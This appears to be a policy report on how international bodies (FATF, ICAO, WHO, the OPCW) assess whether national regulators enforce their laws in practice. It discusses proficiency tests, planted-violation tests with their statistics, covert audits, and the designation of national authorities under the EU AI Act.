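Governments rarely publish records of their own inspections, but many will show them to visitors from other governments. In banking, aviation and public health, international organisations send teams to check whether national authorities do what their laws require. The teams read files and interview officials, and often interview the companies those officials oversee. Unlike the OPCW and the 1540 Committee, they score practice as well as law, and practice usually scores lower.

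### How FATF rates a country

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body that sets rules against money laundering, terrorist financing and the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It has about 40 members, and nine regional bodies apply the same rules and assessment method to most of the rest of the world. Experts lent by several governments carry out each assessment.

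The experts study the country's laws and then visit. Their trip to Türkiye in November 2025 was due to last up to three weeks, with five days of meetings with the financial crimes agency, banks, payment firms and others, according to Daily Sabah's *Global watchdog FATF to visit Türkiye after 'gray list' exit*. FATF's members then discuss and adopt the report, and reviewers check its quality and its consistency with other reports. For example, assessors visited Singapore in July 2025, and FATF adopted its report on the country in February 2026 and published it in May (FATF, 2026).

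Each country gets two sets of ratings. For 40 recommendations, the team asks whether the country has the laws, rules and agencies that FATF requires, and rates each one compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. For 11 outcomes, it asks whether the system works, and rates each one high, substantial, moderate or low. One outcome is that the authorities investigate money laundering and the courts punish offenders. Evidence can include investigations, convictions and confiscated assets. The top two ratings on either scale count as a pass.

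In its *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards*, FATF (2022) compared the two sets for the 120 countries and territories assessed since 2013. On average they passed 76% of the recommendations but only 21% of the outcomes. FATF's members, which include most of the largest economies, averaged 85% and 43%, while the others averaged 73% and 14%. About half of the countries (52%) had adequate rules on who really owns a company, but only 9% applied them effectively.

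Part of the gap comes from comparing ratings from different dates. A country that amends a law can get a new FATF rating for it within a year or two, and the 76% includes these new ratings, but the effectiveness ratings all date from the original assessment. On assessing national risks, for example, 75% of countries passed the recommendation after the new ratings, while about 34% passed the matching outcome. Only 51% had passed the recommendation at the time of the original assessments, so later legal changes account for more than half of that gap. A fair comparison needs both ratings from the same date. Practice does not always lag behind the law, either, since more of FATF's own members had passed the outcome (83%) than the recommendation (about 76%).

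### The round that began in 2024

FATF started a new round of assessments in 2024, using a method designed to give more weight to results. Assessors now re-examine a recommendation only if the country has changed its laws or institutions, which leaves more time to examine how the laws work in practice. They rate the supervision of banks separately from that of lawyers, estate agents and other businesses, whose controls are usually weaker. They also check whether money laundering cases match the country's main risks, so a government can no longer expect a long list of minor cases to improve its rating.

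After the assessment, the country receives a short list of the most important improvements and has three years to make them. If it fails, FATF sends a high-level mission and issues a public statement. The full cycle is supposed to take six years.

The table combines ratings for seven countries, published by FATF (2026) in May, with those for Türkiye, published by FATF (2026) in September.

| Country | Recommendations passed (of 40) | Outcomes passed (of 11) |
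|---|---|---|
| Latvia | 39 | 10 |
| Italy | 36 | 8 |
| Serbia | 36 | 7 |
| Singapore | 38 | 7 |
| Malaysia | 40 | 6 |
| Austria | 39 | 3 |
| Türkiye | 38 | 3 |
| Belgium | 33 | 2 |

Together these countries passed 93% of the recommendations and 52% of the outcomes. Austria and Latvia passed the same number of recommendations, but Latvia passed ten outcomes and Austria three. Malaysia passed every recommendation but fell short on five outcomes. Across the eight countries the two scores are weakly correlated (about 0.3), and without Belgium the correlation is slightly negative. Eight countries are too few to establish a pattern, but the legal scores alone could not have shown which of these countries did best in practice.

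In 2018 the US Treasury accused ABLV, one of Latvia's largest banks, of large-scale money laundering, including transactions for parties linked to North Korea's missile trade, and the bank soon went into liquidation. The scandal gave the government a strong incentive to improve that no training course could have provided, though we cannot tell from the ratings whether it caused the reforms.

Türkiye's laws have changed much faster than its practice. It passed 28 recommendations in the previous round, and legal reforms later raised this to 39, according to Turkish Minute. FATF kept the country on its "grey list" of places under increased monitoring from October 2021 to June 2024. But Türkiye passed only three outcomes in 2026, up from two in FATF's *Turkey's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2019). Two other ratings rose from low to moderate, which is still below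 the pass mark. FATF redefined several outcomes between the rounds, so the comparison is approximate.

The Turkish finance ministry presented the 2026 result as proof that the country had no strategic deficiencies and faced no risk of returning to the grey list, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ministry rules out gray-list risk after FATF review*. A country can fail most of the outcomes without being listed. In the previous round, effectiveness ratings could lead to a review for listing only if a country had at least six low ratings, or at least nine low or moderate ratings with two of them low. Türkiye has eight moderate ratings and no low ones.

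### Proliferation financing

FATF's work on proliferation financing is the closest parallel to resolution 1540, which also forbids the financing of illicit weapons programmes. Recommendation 7 requires countries to freeze, without delay, the assets of people and companies that the Security Council has sanctioned over weapons of mass destruction. Under Outcome 11, assessors judge whether this works in practice.

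FATF (2025) reported that only 16% of assessed countries had a high or substantial rating for outcome 11. The 1540 Committee's 2016 review recorded an enforcement measure against the financing of chemical weapons activities in 161 of 193 states, or 83%. The two figures cover different things, since many states were counted in the Committee's matrix for a general law against funding terrorism, whereas outcome 11 concerns UN sanctions, now mainly those against North Korea. But much of the gap probably arises because the Committee counted penalties in law, while FATF asked for evidence that the system worked.

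FATF's 2022 figures imply that about 25% of countries had passed the outcome by then. The share later fell to 16%, which could have happened without any country getting worse. By 2022 FATF had already assessed most of its own members, which do better on average, so most of the countries added since then were probably weaker.

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence think tank in London, examined 118 of these assessments in *Assessing the Global Response to Proliferation Financing* and found stark differences between adopting the rules and applying them. It also found that countries assessed later did no better than those assessed earlier, although they could see from the published reports what assessors wanted. In the new round, all seven countries in the May table passed the recommendation, but only four passed the outcome. Singapore was among the three that did not. The assessors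 called its overall system competent and well coordinated but wanted more "demonstrable and consistent" results, according to FATF's *Singapore's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2026).

Assessors check whether countries put new UN proliferation sanctions into effect without delay. In a sample of 59 countries, FATF found that only 34% did. If there is a delay, the target of the sanctions can read the announcement and may move the money before banks have a legal duty to freeze it.

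Assessors also interview the businesses that have to apply the rules. In more than two-thirds of the sampled countries, banks and other financial firms had at least a medium understanding of their duties under these sanctions. Among lawyers, estate agents and similar businesses, understanding was poor or unclear in 70% of countries. A visiting team could also interview chemical dealers at little cost. If nine out of ten dealers in the ink factory's country had no idea whether buyers of thiodiglycol had anything to declare, the team would learn more about the law's effect than it would from reading the statute.

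However, even a good team can see only the assets that a country has frozen, not those it missed. Levi, Reuter and Halliday (2018) raised this problem for money laundering in general in *Can the AML System Be Evaluated Without Better Data?*, arguing that nobody has a sound estimate of how much laundering takes place. Investigations, prosecutions and convictions, which FATF itself describes as "actual outputs", are much better evidence than a law, but they don't show what share of offences a country detects.

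### Aviation safety audits

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, audits how governments oversee airlines, airports, pilots and air traffic control. It checks the national authority that is supposed to inspect airlines, rather than the airlines themselves, so its audits are a close model for assessing a chemicals authority.

ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* describes how auditors work through a standard list of questions, each of which belongs to one of eight "critical elements". The first five elements establish a safety system, and the last three implement it. The country's score is the percentage of applicable questions with a satisfactory answer. If the auditors cannot get enough evidence that the country meets a requirement, they record a deficiency and the score falls, so the country has to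 prove that it complies. In a 1540 matrix, missing evidence leads only to a blank, which the Committee does not treat as a failure.

ICAO (2025) published these worldwide averages:

| Element | Purpose | 2014 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | Establish | 73.9% | 78.3% | +4.4 |
| Detailed regulations | Establish | 65.8% | 74.9% | +9.1 |
| Authority and its functions | Establish | 60.8% | 72.6% | +11.8 |
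| Qualified technical staff | Establish | 48.5% | 63.2% | +14.7 |
| Guidance, tools and safety information | Establish | 63.8% | 71.7% | +7.9 |
| Licensing and certification | Put to work | 69.4% | 74.0% | +4.6 |
| Surveillance | Put to work | 58.6% | 63.1% | +4.5 |
| Resolving safety problems | Put to work | 55.1% | 57.1% | +2.0 |

In 2014 the two groups were almost level, with simple averages of 62.6% for establishing a system and 61.0% for putting it to work. By 2024 the first had risen to 72.1%, but the second only to 64.7%. Ten years of reform and assistance therefore did more to build authorities than to get them to inspect and correct. ICAO's single overall score, about 68% at the end of 2024, does not show this gap. Asian Aviation reported that resolving safety problems, qualified staff and surveillance were still the weakest elements in ICAO's 2025 figures.

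The largest gain was in qualified staff, so the improvement went well beyond passing laws. But some of the difference between the groups may come from ICAO's procedures. ICAO can check laws and written procedures without a visit, so a government can get a new regulation approved by sending in the text. ICAO usually can't check evidence of inspections until a team visits. Scores for laws may therefore be more up to date than scores for surveillance, which is a milder version of the timing problem in FATF's figures.

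The questions on practice can also end up checking paperwork. ICAO's standard for surveillance requires "documented surveillance processes", and an authority may have a good manual that its inspectors ignore. ICAO appears to know this. In 2026 it trained more than 110 auditors on a new set of safety management questions, and according to ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026), the course covered how to tell whether a process is meaningfully used or only formally exists.

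Large jumps in a score need similar care. Omobola reported in the Nigerian newspaper Vanguard that Nigeria's score rose from 70.23% to 91.45% after an ICAO validation mission in 2026. On these missions, experts check whether a country has corrected deficiencies found earlier. Nigeria may well have fixed a great deal, but because the experts concentrate on those deficiencies, they are less likely to notice if something that was satisfactory in the last full audit has since deteriorated.

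### Do better audit scores mean fewer accidents?

Aviation should be a good field for testing whether such scores matter, because crashes are hard to hide. ICAO charts yearly fatal accidents from 1999 to 2024 alongside the main stages of its audit programme. But the chart does not include countries' scores, and it cannot separate the effect of the audits from the effects of safer aircraft, better navigation and better pilot training, which came in over the same period.

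Comparing countries would be more informative, but fatal accidents are rare in small countries. A country with 20,000 flights a year and a fatal accident rate of one per million flights would average one such accident every 50 years. If lax oversight raised the risk fivefold, it would still average only one every ten years. The aircraft that crashes may also belong to an airline that another country certified. Accident investigation is the weakest of ICAO's eight audit areas, at 56%, so the countries with the poorest oversight may also know least about what caused their accidents.

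ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern", a public warning about an immediate risk, such as an authority that lets an airline fly without meeting the minimum standards. From 2022 to 2024 it identified 11 of these concerns, and five were resolved. At the end of 2024, nine remained open in six countries, according to ICAO. For a passenger or a neighbouring government, such a warning is more useful than a surveillance score of 63%.

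### Health scores and the COVID-19 pandemic

The International Health Regulations, a binding agreement on the spread of disease, require countries to be able to detect, report and respond to outbreaks. The World Health Organization (WHO) uses both self-reported and external scores for these duties. Each government scores itself every year and sends the results to WHO. Since 2016, governments have also been able to invite a joint external evaluation. The government first scores itself on subjects such as laboratories, disease surveillance and emergency response. Foreign experts then visit for about a week, discuss the evidence with national officials and agree with them on a score from 1 to 5 for each indicator. More than 100 countries have taken part.

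WHO introduced the visits after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, when a review committee advised it to stop relying on self-assessment alone. In *Measuring Global Health Security*, Tsai and Katz (2018) found that countries tended to give themselves higher scores than they received in the joint evaluations. The joint scores may also be too high, because the host government has to agree to them.

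Just as the pandemic began, *Health Security Capacities in the Context of COVID-19 Outbreak* (Kandel et al., 2020) used self-reported scores from 182 countries to rate their operational readiness. It placed 104 countries (57%) in the top two of five levels, though few of them would have described themselves as ready a few months later.

The external scores did not do much better. Haider and colleagues (2020) compared them with COVID-19 deaths per million people in the first half of 2020 and found that countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths (a correlation of 0.37). The scores also did little to predict how soon a country found its first case. The Global Health Security Index, which researchers compile from public documents without visiting, had a correlation with deaths of 0.31. The two sets of scores agreed closely with each other (0.82), but that does not guarantee that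 either predicts how a country will fare in an outbreak.

A larger study in *The Lancet* (COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators, 2022) covered 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. After adjusting for differences such as the age of the population, it found no meaningful link between preparedness indices and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Higher trust in government and in other people was more closely associated with lower infection rates.

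The early correlations between the scores and raw COVID-19 death counts were misleading. Rich countries tend to score well, but they also have more old people, who were much more likely to die of the disease, and they count deaths more completely. Ledesma and colleagues (2023) adjusted for both in a study of 183 countries and found that a higher Global Health Security Index score was associated with fewer excess deaths. Several of them had worked on the index, and their result applies to the index, not to the joint evaluations.

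The scores also measured whether a country had laboratories and emergency plans, but could not predict whether its leaders would use them. A death rate depends on hospitals, housing, politics and luck as well, so it is a harsh test of an evaluation meant to find gaps in a health system. But governments and journalists had used the scores as a general measure of preparedness, and the evidence for that use is poor. A chemicals authority has the narrower job of finding particular violations, so its assessors could use a fairer test, such as planting a few violations and checking whether the authority finds them.

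### Objections to expert visits

Visits take a lot of time and skilled labour. ICAO carried out 36 full audits from 2022 to 2024, or about 12 a year. At that rate, it would need more than 15 years to return to all 187 countries it has audited. It is now considering time limits for results, since a score can remain in place after the officials who earned it have left. Countries also delay, with seven postponements and only 20 completed activities in 2025. ICAO and FATF keep the cost down by borrowing experts from governments, and they can visit the riskiest countries first. This would be a practical model for a body as small as the 1540 Committee's group of experts, although the lending governments still have to pay the staff.

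Expert ratings are partly a matter of opinion. The line between "moderate" and "substantial" effectiveness depends on whether a country needs "major" or "moderate" improvements, and two competent teams could disagree about which it needs. ICAO's long list of standard questions leaves less room for disagreement, but it encourages auditors to look for things that are easy to verify, such as manuals. FATF's approach allows more judgment about what matters and produces less precise scores. Its reviewers compare reports for consistency before publication. A better check would be to send two teams to the same country separately and see how often their ratings match. This would be expensive, but it would only have to be done a few times.

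Political pressure is harder to rule out. FATF's members adopt each other's reports, and any of them may want leniency when it is assessed itself. But FATF does not appear to protect rich members in the new ratings. Belgium passed two outcomes and Austria three, while Serbia, which is poorer and belongs only to a regional body, passed seven. A different body assessed Serbia, so the assessors could account for part of the difference. The joint health evaluations are more exposed to pressure because the host country helps to set its own score.

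Governments prepare for a visit. Nearly two-thirds of the 59 countries in FATF's sample had finished a national risk assessment within a year of the assessors' arrival, and for more than half it was their first. Some were probably written for the assessors. A late document is still useful if officials go on to use it, but in many cases they had not had time to do so, which lowered their countries' effectiveness ratings. RUSI found that countries assessed later did no better on proliferation financing, which also suggests that last-minute preparation is difficult, because a government can write a strategy in six months but cannot produce several years of investigations in that time.

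The most serious objection is that the penalties fall mainly on poorer countries. FATF has publicly identified more than 80 countries and territories with serious weaknesses. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, International Monetary Fund, 2021) estimated that grey-listing reduces capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. Foreign banks may also close accounts in a listed country because checking each customer costs more than the business is worth. These losses leave a country that lacks trained investigators with less money to hire them.

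FATF replies that the pressure works, since more than 60 of those countries had made the required reforms and left the process by 2022. It removed Algeria and Namibia from the list in June 2026. It has also conceded part of the objection by changing its approach to the least developed countries. Since October 2024 it has not normally prioritised them for listing unless they pose a significant risk, and it gives them more time to improve first. This is sensible, but it makes the penalty weakest in some of the places where practice is furthest behind the law. Türkiye's experience also suggests that even a strong penalty can change laws much faster than it changes how investigators work.

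### Why states let the assessors in

Countries accept FATF's visits largely because refusing would hurt them financially. A government that refuses to take part in a regional body, or does not allow its results to be published on time, can be reviewed for the grey list. A group of rich countries whose banks handle much of the world's money started the system, so other countries had little choice but to accept it if they wanted easy access to those banks.

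In aviation, one country's weak oversight directly endangers another's citizens. According to the reference article *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*, ICAO's members raised concerns in 1992 that some governments could not carry out their safety duties, and an ICAO resolution later made regular audits mandatory. The audits began in 1999. By then the United States had been assessing foreign aviation authorities itself for several years, and airlines from countries that failed could not start new services there. Governments found an international audit easier to accept when the alternative was an American one. ICAO now publishes the scores in its *Safety Audit Results*, where anyone can compare countries.

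The health evaluations carry no comparable penalty, and countries invite them partly because a published list of gaps helps attract donors. This makes governments more willing to accept the visits, but it also gives them a reason to welcome low scores in areas where they want money.

Chemical controls offer less leverage than banking or aviation. The Convention bans trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, which gives a country with a chemical industry a good reason to join. But once it has joined, it can keep trading in them whether or not its authority ever inspects a factory.

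## What tests with known answers show

FATF's assessors can count the assets that a country has frozen, but not the ones it missed. In a test with planted violations, the tester knows how many there are to find. For example, if the tester hides ten false figures in company returns and a chemicals authority finds seven, the authority's detection rate for that kind of error is 70%.

A known detection rate also makes it possible to estimate the total number of errors from ordinary case counts. If the authority finds 70% of errors and catches 14 real ones in the same year, there were probably about 20, and it missed about six. This only works if the planted errors were about as hard to find as the real ones, and ten planted errors are too few for a precise estimate.

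### How the OPCW tests laboratories

The OPCW already uses tests with known answers, but for chemists rather than regulators. It relies on outside "designated laboratories" to analyse the samples its teams collect. In 2024, for example, two of them separately examined a grenade shell and two soil samples from a trench in Ukraine, and the OPCW said the results indicated the riot control agent CS. A mistake in such work could clear a guilty government or incriminate an innocent one.

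The OPCW runs a proficiency test for environmental samples about twice a year. One experienced laboratory prepares the samples and adds the chemicals, and another helps to mark the results. In the 58th test, which ran from October 2025 to March 2026, a South Korean defence laboratory prepared the samples and a Spanish one reviewed the answers (OPCW, 2026). The samples contained seven planted chemicals, including thiodiglycol, the ink factory's solvent.

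Participants have 15 days to analyse the samples, according to *A quarter century of chemical weapons prevention* (2025) by Dstl, the British defence laboratory designated since 1999. They must name each chemical and supply enough data to prove that it is there. They then have two weeks to comment on a preliminary evaluation.

| Grade | Chemicals named and proved, out of seven | Laboratories in the 58th test |
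|---|---|---|
| A | Seven | 12 |
| B | Six | 8 |
| C | Four or five | 3 |
| D | Three or fewer | 2 |

The table covers the 25 laboratories that took the test for a grade, not the five others that took it as a trial. The OPCW publishes every laboratory's score by name, but it does not publish inspection findings or trade discrepancies by country.

The 25 graded laboratories each had seven planted chemicals to identify. Together they named 170 of the 175 (97%) but gave sufficient data to prove only 147 (84%). A Hungarian military laboratory named all seven but got a D because its data were not sufficient for any of them. All 25 laboratories named N-(2-hydroxyethyl)thiomorpholine, but only 16 proved it, while 23 named thiodiglycol and 22 proved it.

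A chemicals authority could easily have the same trouble. An inspector may correctly suspect that a factory is using thiodiglycol but lack the records to prove it in court. A test of an authority should therefore count the violations it suspected separately from those it could prove.

The OPCW also counts it as an error when a laboratory reports a chemical that is not in the sample. Otherwise, a laboratory could score well by naming every chemical it could think of. Similarly, an authority could find all ten planted errors by marking every company return as suspicious, so the pile also needs plenty of correct returns. After any error, a laboratory must explain the cause and what it has done about it before the OPCW will let it take the next test.

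### Gaining and losing designation

Laboratories usually begin with a simpler competency test, according to the OPCW's *Designated Laboratories*. To become designated, a laboratory needs an accredited quality system and must have taken part in at least three of the last five proficiency tests, with three As, or two As and a B, in its last three. It must then take a test every year, with limited exceptions. If it does badly, the OPCW can suspend or withdraw its designation, and in either case stops sending it real samples.

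At the end of 2024, the OPCW had 30 designated laboratories for environmental samples, in 25 countries. The OPCW's *Status of Laboratories Designated for the Analysis of Authentic Environmental Samples* (2026) lists 29 in 24 countries as of March 2026, including four that the OPCW had suspended. Those four appear to be one laboratory each in India, Japan, Poland and Romania, the only ones whose grades fell short of the standard over their last three tests.

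| Regional group | End of 2024 | March 2026 | Below the standard in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Europe and others (including the US and Australia) | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Asia | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| Eastern Europe | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Africa | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Africa's only designated laboratory, in Algeria, was no longer on the list in March 2026. Counting the four suspensions, the OPCW had lost the use of five of its 30 laboratories in about 15 months. The network has therefore grown less than the totals suggest. The OPCW could use 25 laboratories in March 2026, the same number as in its 2023 report, which listed 26 with one suspended (OPCW, 2023). The year before, it had listed 25 and mentioned no suspensions (OPCW, 2022).

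These results can get worse as well as better, which makes them much more informative than the OPCW's count of national laws. The Japanese laboratory received its designation in August 2024, got a C in the test that began later that year, then another C and a B. Nobody would have noticed the decline if the OPCW had tested the laboratory once and kept the result on file.

The tests also show whether some of the OPCW's assistance is working. Its twinning programme pairs a laboratory that wants designation with one that has it. In 2024 it had three pairs: Algeria with Germany, South Africa with the Netherlands, and Morocco's police laboratory with Lawrence Livermore in the United States. In the 58th test, the Moroccan laboratory, taking part as a trial, proved the presence of all seven chemicals, and the South African laboratory proved six. The Algerian laboratory gained its designation in April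 2024 but later lost its place on the list.

Three laboratories are too few to judge the programme, and the Moroccan chemists might have done just as well without American help. But the test results are better evidence than the OPCW has for almost any of its other assistance, because someone checked what the recipients could do.

The scores also indicate what kind of help a laboratory needs. Kenya's government laboratory named four of the seven chemicals and proved three, so it needs to get better at finding them. Tanzania's named six but proved none, so its chemists can evidently find most of the chemicals and would probably benefit more from a course on documenting results than from new equipment.

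A good score shows that a laboratory is skilled, but not what its government intends. Both of Russia's designated laboratories got an A in every test they took from 2023 to 2025, while Britain was accusing the Russian state of poisoning people with the kinds of substances such laboratories can identify.

### What National Authorities practise

National Authorities face no comparable test. According to the OPCW, 60 people from 26 countries took an online course in 2024 on declarations and receiving inspectors. The OPCW does not report how many could fill in a declaration correctly afterwards.

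The OPCW tests some trainees, but it has not extended this testing to the officials who are supposed to enforce the Convention in their own countries. In 2024 it worked with the Czech fire service's training institute to assess what East African instructors knew about chemical agents and how well they taught it. Its own new inspectors took part in a mock inspection with British support.

The April 2026 course in Kuala Lumpur came closer. Abdul announced it as training for South-East Asian parties, and the OPCW ran it as a pilot that included a mock inspection of a plant. Participants practised receiving an inspection team, which is useful because a badly prepared host can waste much of a short visit. But rehearsing a visit is different from looking for something hidden. The trainers could have turned the exercise into a test by putting a false figure in the mock plant's declaration and counting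 how many participants noticed.

The OPCW also rehearses challenge inspections, short-notice visits that no party has ever requested, so exercises are the only experience anyone has of them. These exercises mainly prepare the OPCW's own staff, not the authorities of the countries inspectors would visit.

Exercises under the nuclear test ban treaty go further. The treaty is not yet in force, but its monitoring stations already send earthquake, sound and radioactivity data to Vienna. Member states can receive the data through their national data centres, and each state is responsible for judging whether an event was a nuclear explosion. Since 2007 the centres have held joint preparedness exercises. The organisers choose a real seismic event or invent a scenario, sometimes with simulated traces of radioactive gas, and each centre tries to work out what happened and where. The participants then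 compare their analyses at a workshop.

When the scenario is invented, the organisers know the right answer and could score every centre. But the exercises are voluntary and have no pass mark, and no centre loses its status for getting the location wrong. This probably encourages weaker centres to join, and it also means a government can take part for years without outsiders learning whether its analysts are improving.

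A similar exercise for chemicals authorities would be cheap. The OPCW could invent returns for 30 companies, add errors of the kind it already describes in its guidance on trade discrepancies, such as litres entered as kilograms, and send the same file to every authority that wanted to take part. This would test how well officials check paperwork, but not whether they could find a factory that had sent in no return.

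### Tests without warning

In *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2014) report their covert test of an international rule, the largest known test of its kind. The FATF rule requires anyone who forms companies for clients to identify each company's real owner. Criminals want companies that nobody can trace to them, so a firm that skips this step defeats much of the law's purpose.

The researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company. They sent more than 7,400 emails to about 3,700 firms in 182 countries and recorded which identity documents each firm asked for. Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification and 22% did not ask for any. Firms in poorer countries followed the rule more often than those in rich countries, and firms in tax havens followed it most often.

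This is nearly the reverse of FATF's own effectiveness ratings, in which its members, many of them rich, did far better than other countries. Both results can be right, because FATF rates a whole system and the experiment tested a single duty. But the experiment is a reason not to assume that a capable state enforces every rule well. Other governments had been pressuring tax havens for years, which may explain the havens' results better than the skill of their regulators does.

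The researchers also randomly varied the wording of the emails to compare its effects. Mentioning the international rules did not make firms more likely to follow them, even when the email referred to penalties. Offering extra money for secrecy made firms much less likely to ask for documents. A government that relied on telling firms about the law would learn that ignorance was not the main problem.

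The experiment has some weaknesses as a measure of enforcement. Many firms never replied, either because they were suspicious or perhaps because they were too busy. A firm that didn't ask for identification by email might have asked for a passport before completing the sale. The experiment also measured the conduct of firms rather than regulators, although strict enforcement by regulators should have reduced the number of careless firms.

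The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, has tested regulators by covertly trying to obtain licences for radioactive material that could be used in a dirty bomb. In 2007 it reported two attempts, one of which it withdrew and the other of which succeeded. In 2016 it reported three attempts. Regulators stopped two and granted a licence in the third.

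Five attempts are too few to estimate how often the system fails. Regulators stopped two of three in the later test, which is compatible with a true success rate of anywhere from 9% to 99%. GAO could still show that there was a problem, because a single licence in the wrong hands could be enough for an attack. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its procedures after the 2007 result, but the later test showed that they could still fail.

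### How many planted violations are enough

An authority that finds seven of ten planted violations has an observed detection rate of 70%, but it may have been lucky or unlucky. The usual way to express this is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in at least 95% of repeated tests. For seven out of ten it runs from about 35% to 93%. More plants make it narrower:

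| Found | Observed rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 70% | 35% to 93% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 46% to 88% |
| 35 of 50 | 70% | 55% to 82% |
| 70 of 100 | 70% | 60% to 79% |

The authority that caught 14 real errors in a year may therefore have faced between 15 and 40, depending on where the true value lies in the first interval. This range is wide, but it is more useful than the count alone.

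A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true detection rate is *p* and the plants are independent, the chance of finding all ten is *p* multiplied by itself ten times:

chance of ten out of ten = *p*¹⁰

An authority that detects 74% of violations has about a 5% chance of finding ten out of ten. By the usual standard, a result of ten out of ten is therefore compatible with an authority that misses about a quarter of violations. To show with the same confidence that its detection rate is at least 90%, the authority would have to find 29 out of 29, and to show that it is at least 95%, 59 out of 59.

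Showing that training helped is harder still. If an authority finds five of ten planted violations before a course and eight of ten after it, chance could explain the gain. Were the 13 successes divided at random between the two tests, the later test would have eight or more of them about 17% of the time. To have an 80% chance of confirming a real improvement in the detection rate from 50% to 80%, the tester would need about 40 planted violations before the course and 40 after it.

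No small country could take that many planted violations. Its chemicals authority may know of only 30 companies, and inspectors who kept coming across them would soon realize they were being tested. Pooling results from several countries would help. Ten planted violations in each of 20 assisted countries would make 200, and if inspectors found 140, the estimate of the average detection rate would be roughly 63% to 76%. The true uncertainty would be somewhat larger, because the ten results from each country depend on the same few inspectors.

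A donor could use the pooled figure to judge whether the programme was working on average, but could not tell which of the 20 authorities was weak unless a result was extreme. An authority that found none of its ten would have a true rate of at most about 26%, by the same calculation as for a perfect score, so it would clearly need help even without a larger sample.

Planted cases also have to vary in difficulty. A litre-for-kilogram error tests whether a clerk reads carefully, while an unexplained sale in a cooperating dealer's ledger tests whether an inspector follows a lead to the buyer. If testers plant only easy cases, the detection rate will be high but will give little indication of whether inspectors would find an ink factory whose owner is trying to stay hidden. Testers should therefore report results separately for each kind of case, even though each result will then be based on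 fewer cases.

### Consent, law and cost

GAO can run covert tests because Congress has authorised it to investigate federal programmes. The OPCW has no such authority over its members. In many countries it is a crime to give a regulator false information, and a foreign organisation that planted a violation without permission would look much like an intelligence service.

A government could solve this by agreeing in advance to a test at some point in the year, without telling the inspectors when or where. A minister or the national auditor would authorise it in writing and keep a sealed list of the plants. The tester would use false paperwork, not real weapon ingredients, and somebody would need to be on call to stop the test if police were about to raid a cooperating company. The minister might still warn the inspectors. An independent auditor would have less reason to, since a bad result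 would not embarrass the auditor's own department.

Governments that expect to do well are the most likely to agree, so the results would not represent all countries. Donors could reduce this problem by responding to a poor score with more help instead of less money. They could also keep individual scores from the first round confidential, as long as they published the average.

Good tests take a long time to develop. Preparing the samples for one proficiency test takes months, according to Dstl. The OPCW held seven exercises on biological toxins from 2016 to 2024, followed by a trial test, and in March 2026 it reported on another trial, on ricin (OPCW, 2026). After ten years, it still had no official test for toxins. Testing an authority involves simpler materials than testing a laboratory, but the organisers would need several attempts to learn which planted cases were too obvious and which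 were impossible to detect.

The OPCW has a sensible way to share the work. A laboratory that prepares the samples or reviews the answers can't take the test itself, so the OPCW instead gives it a grade for doing that job properly. Both assisting laboratories in the 58th test received an A. Experienced chemicals authorities could prepare tests for others on the same terms.

### Whether a pass predicts daily work

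Laboratories know when they are taking an OPCW test, and Dstl describes staff working long hours and weekends to finish within the 15 days. The test may be a fair measure of how a laboratory would analyse samples from an alleged chemical attack, when it would also put other work aside. But it is a poor guide to how carefully the same people do routine work, which is most of what a chemicals authority does.

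Drug testing provides some direct evidence. In *Crisis in Drug Testing* (1985), Hansen, Caudill and Boone tested 13 American laboratories that analysed urine for methadone clinics. They sent prepared samples through the clinics, so the laboratories took them for patients' samples. The share of cocaine samples that each laboratory missed ranged from 0 to 100%. After comparing these results with those of open tests, the researchers concluded that the laboratories took more care with samples they knew were tests.

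An announced test measures roughly the best an authority can do. A failure is strong evidence of a problem, because officials who miss an error when they are looking for it are unlikely to notice one when they are not. A pass shows that officials have the skill but not that they use it, since an authority could find all ten errors in an exercise and still leave real company returns unopened for months.

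Unannounced tests are closer to daily work, but they can only test the work an authority actually does. If inspectors never visit dealers, a suspicious entry planted in a dealer's ledger will go undetected, and the authority will score zero without having made a mistake during an inspection. Trainers might then wrongly respond with a course on reading ledgers, so the tester should also record whether inspectors visited the dealer.

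## What reporting on AI governance counts so far

The European Union's AI Act is the largest attempt so far to make governments set up offices that enforce rules on AI. It became law in August 2024 and gave the 27 member states a year to choose their regulators. Since then, public reporting has mainly covered whether states have named these regulators, and rarely what the regulators have done.

Under the EU's AI Act, national authorities oversee AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The European Commission oversees general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, and only it can enforce the rules on them (Marcelin 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*). An international agreement on AI activity would mostly concern large models, so even if every member state had its national authorities in place, that would show little about Europe's ability to check a training run.

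### Naming the authorities

By 2 August 2025, each EU member state had to designate two kinds of authority. A market surveillance authority checks AI systems already on sale and can impose fines. A notifying authority approves the organisations that assess certain high-risk systems before sale. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* (Pinto, 2025) found that only Denmark and Lithuania had legally designated theirs in time. A week before the deadline, 21 states had not sent a bill to parliament and 13 had not announced which authorities they would choose.

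ECO News' *Portugal is not alone* (2025) counted seven states on the Commission's official list a month after the deadline. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, tracks both kinds of authority. In June 2026 its tracker showed nine states with both, 12 with one authority or only a plan, and six with neither.

| Date | What the count covers | States, out of 27 | Source |
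|---|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Authorities designated in law | 2 | Pinto |
| September 2025 | Contact points on the Commission's list | 7 | ECO News |
| March 2026 | Contact points on the Commission's list | 8 | Marcelin |
| June 2026 | Both kinds of authority designated | 9 | Future of Life Institute |
| June 2026 | Existing bodies listed as protectors of fundamental rights | 27 | Future of Life Institute |

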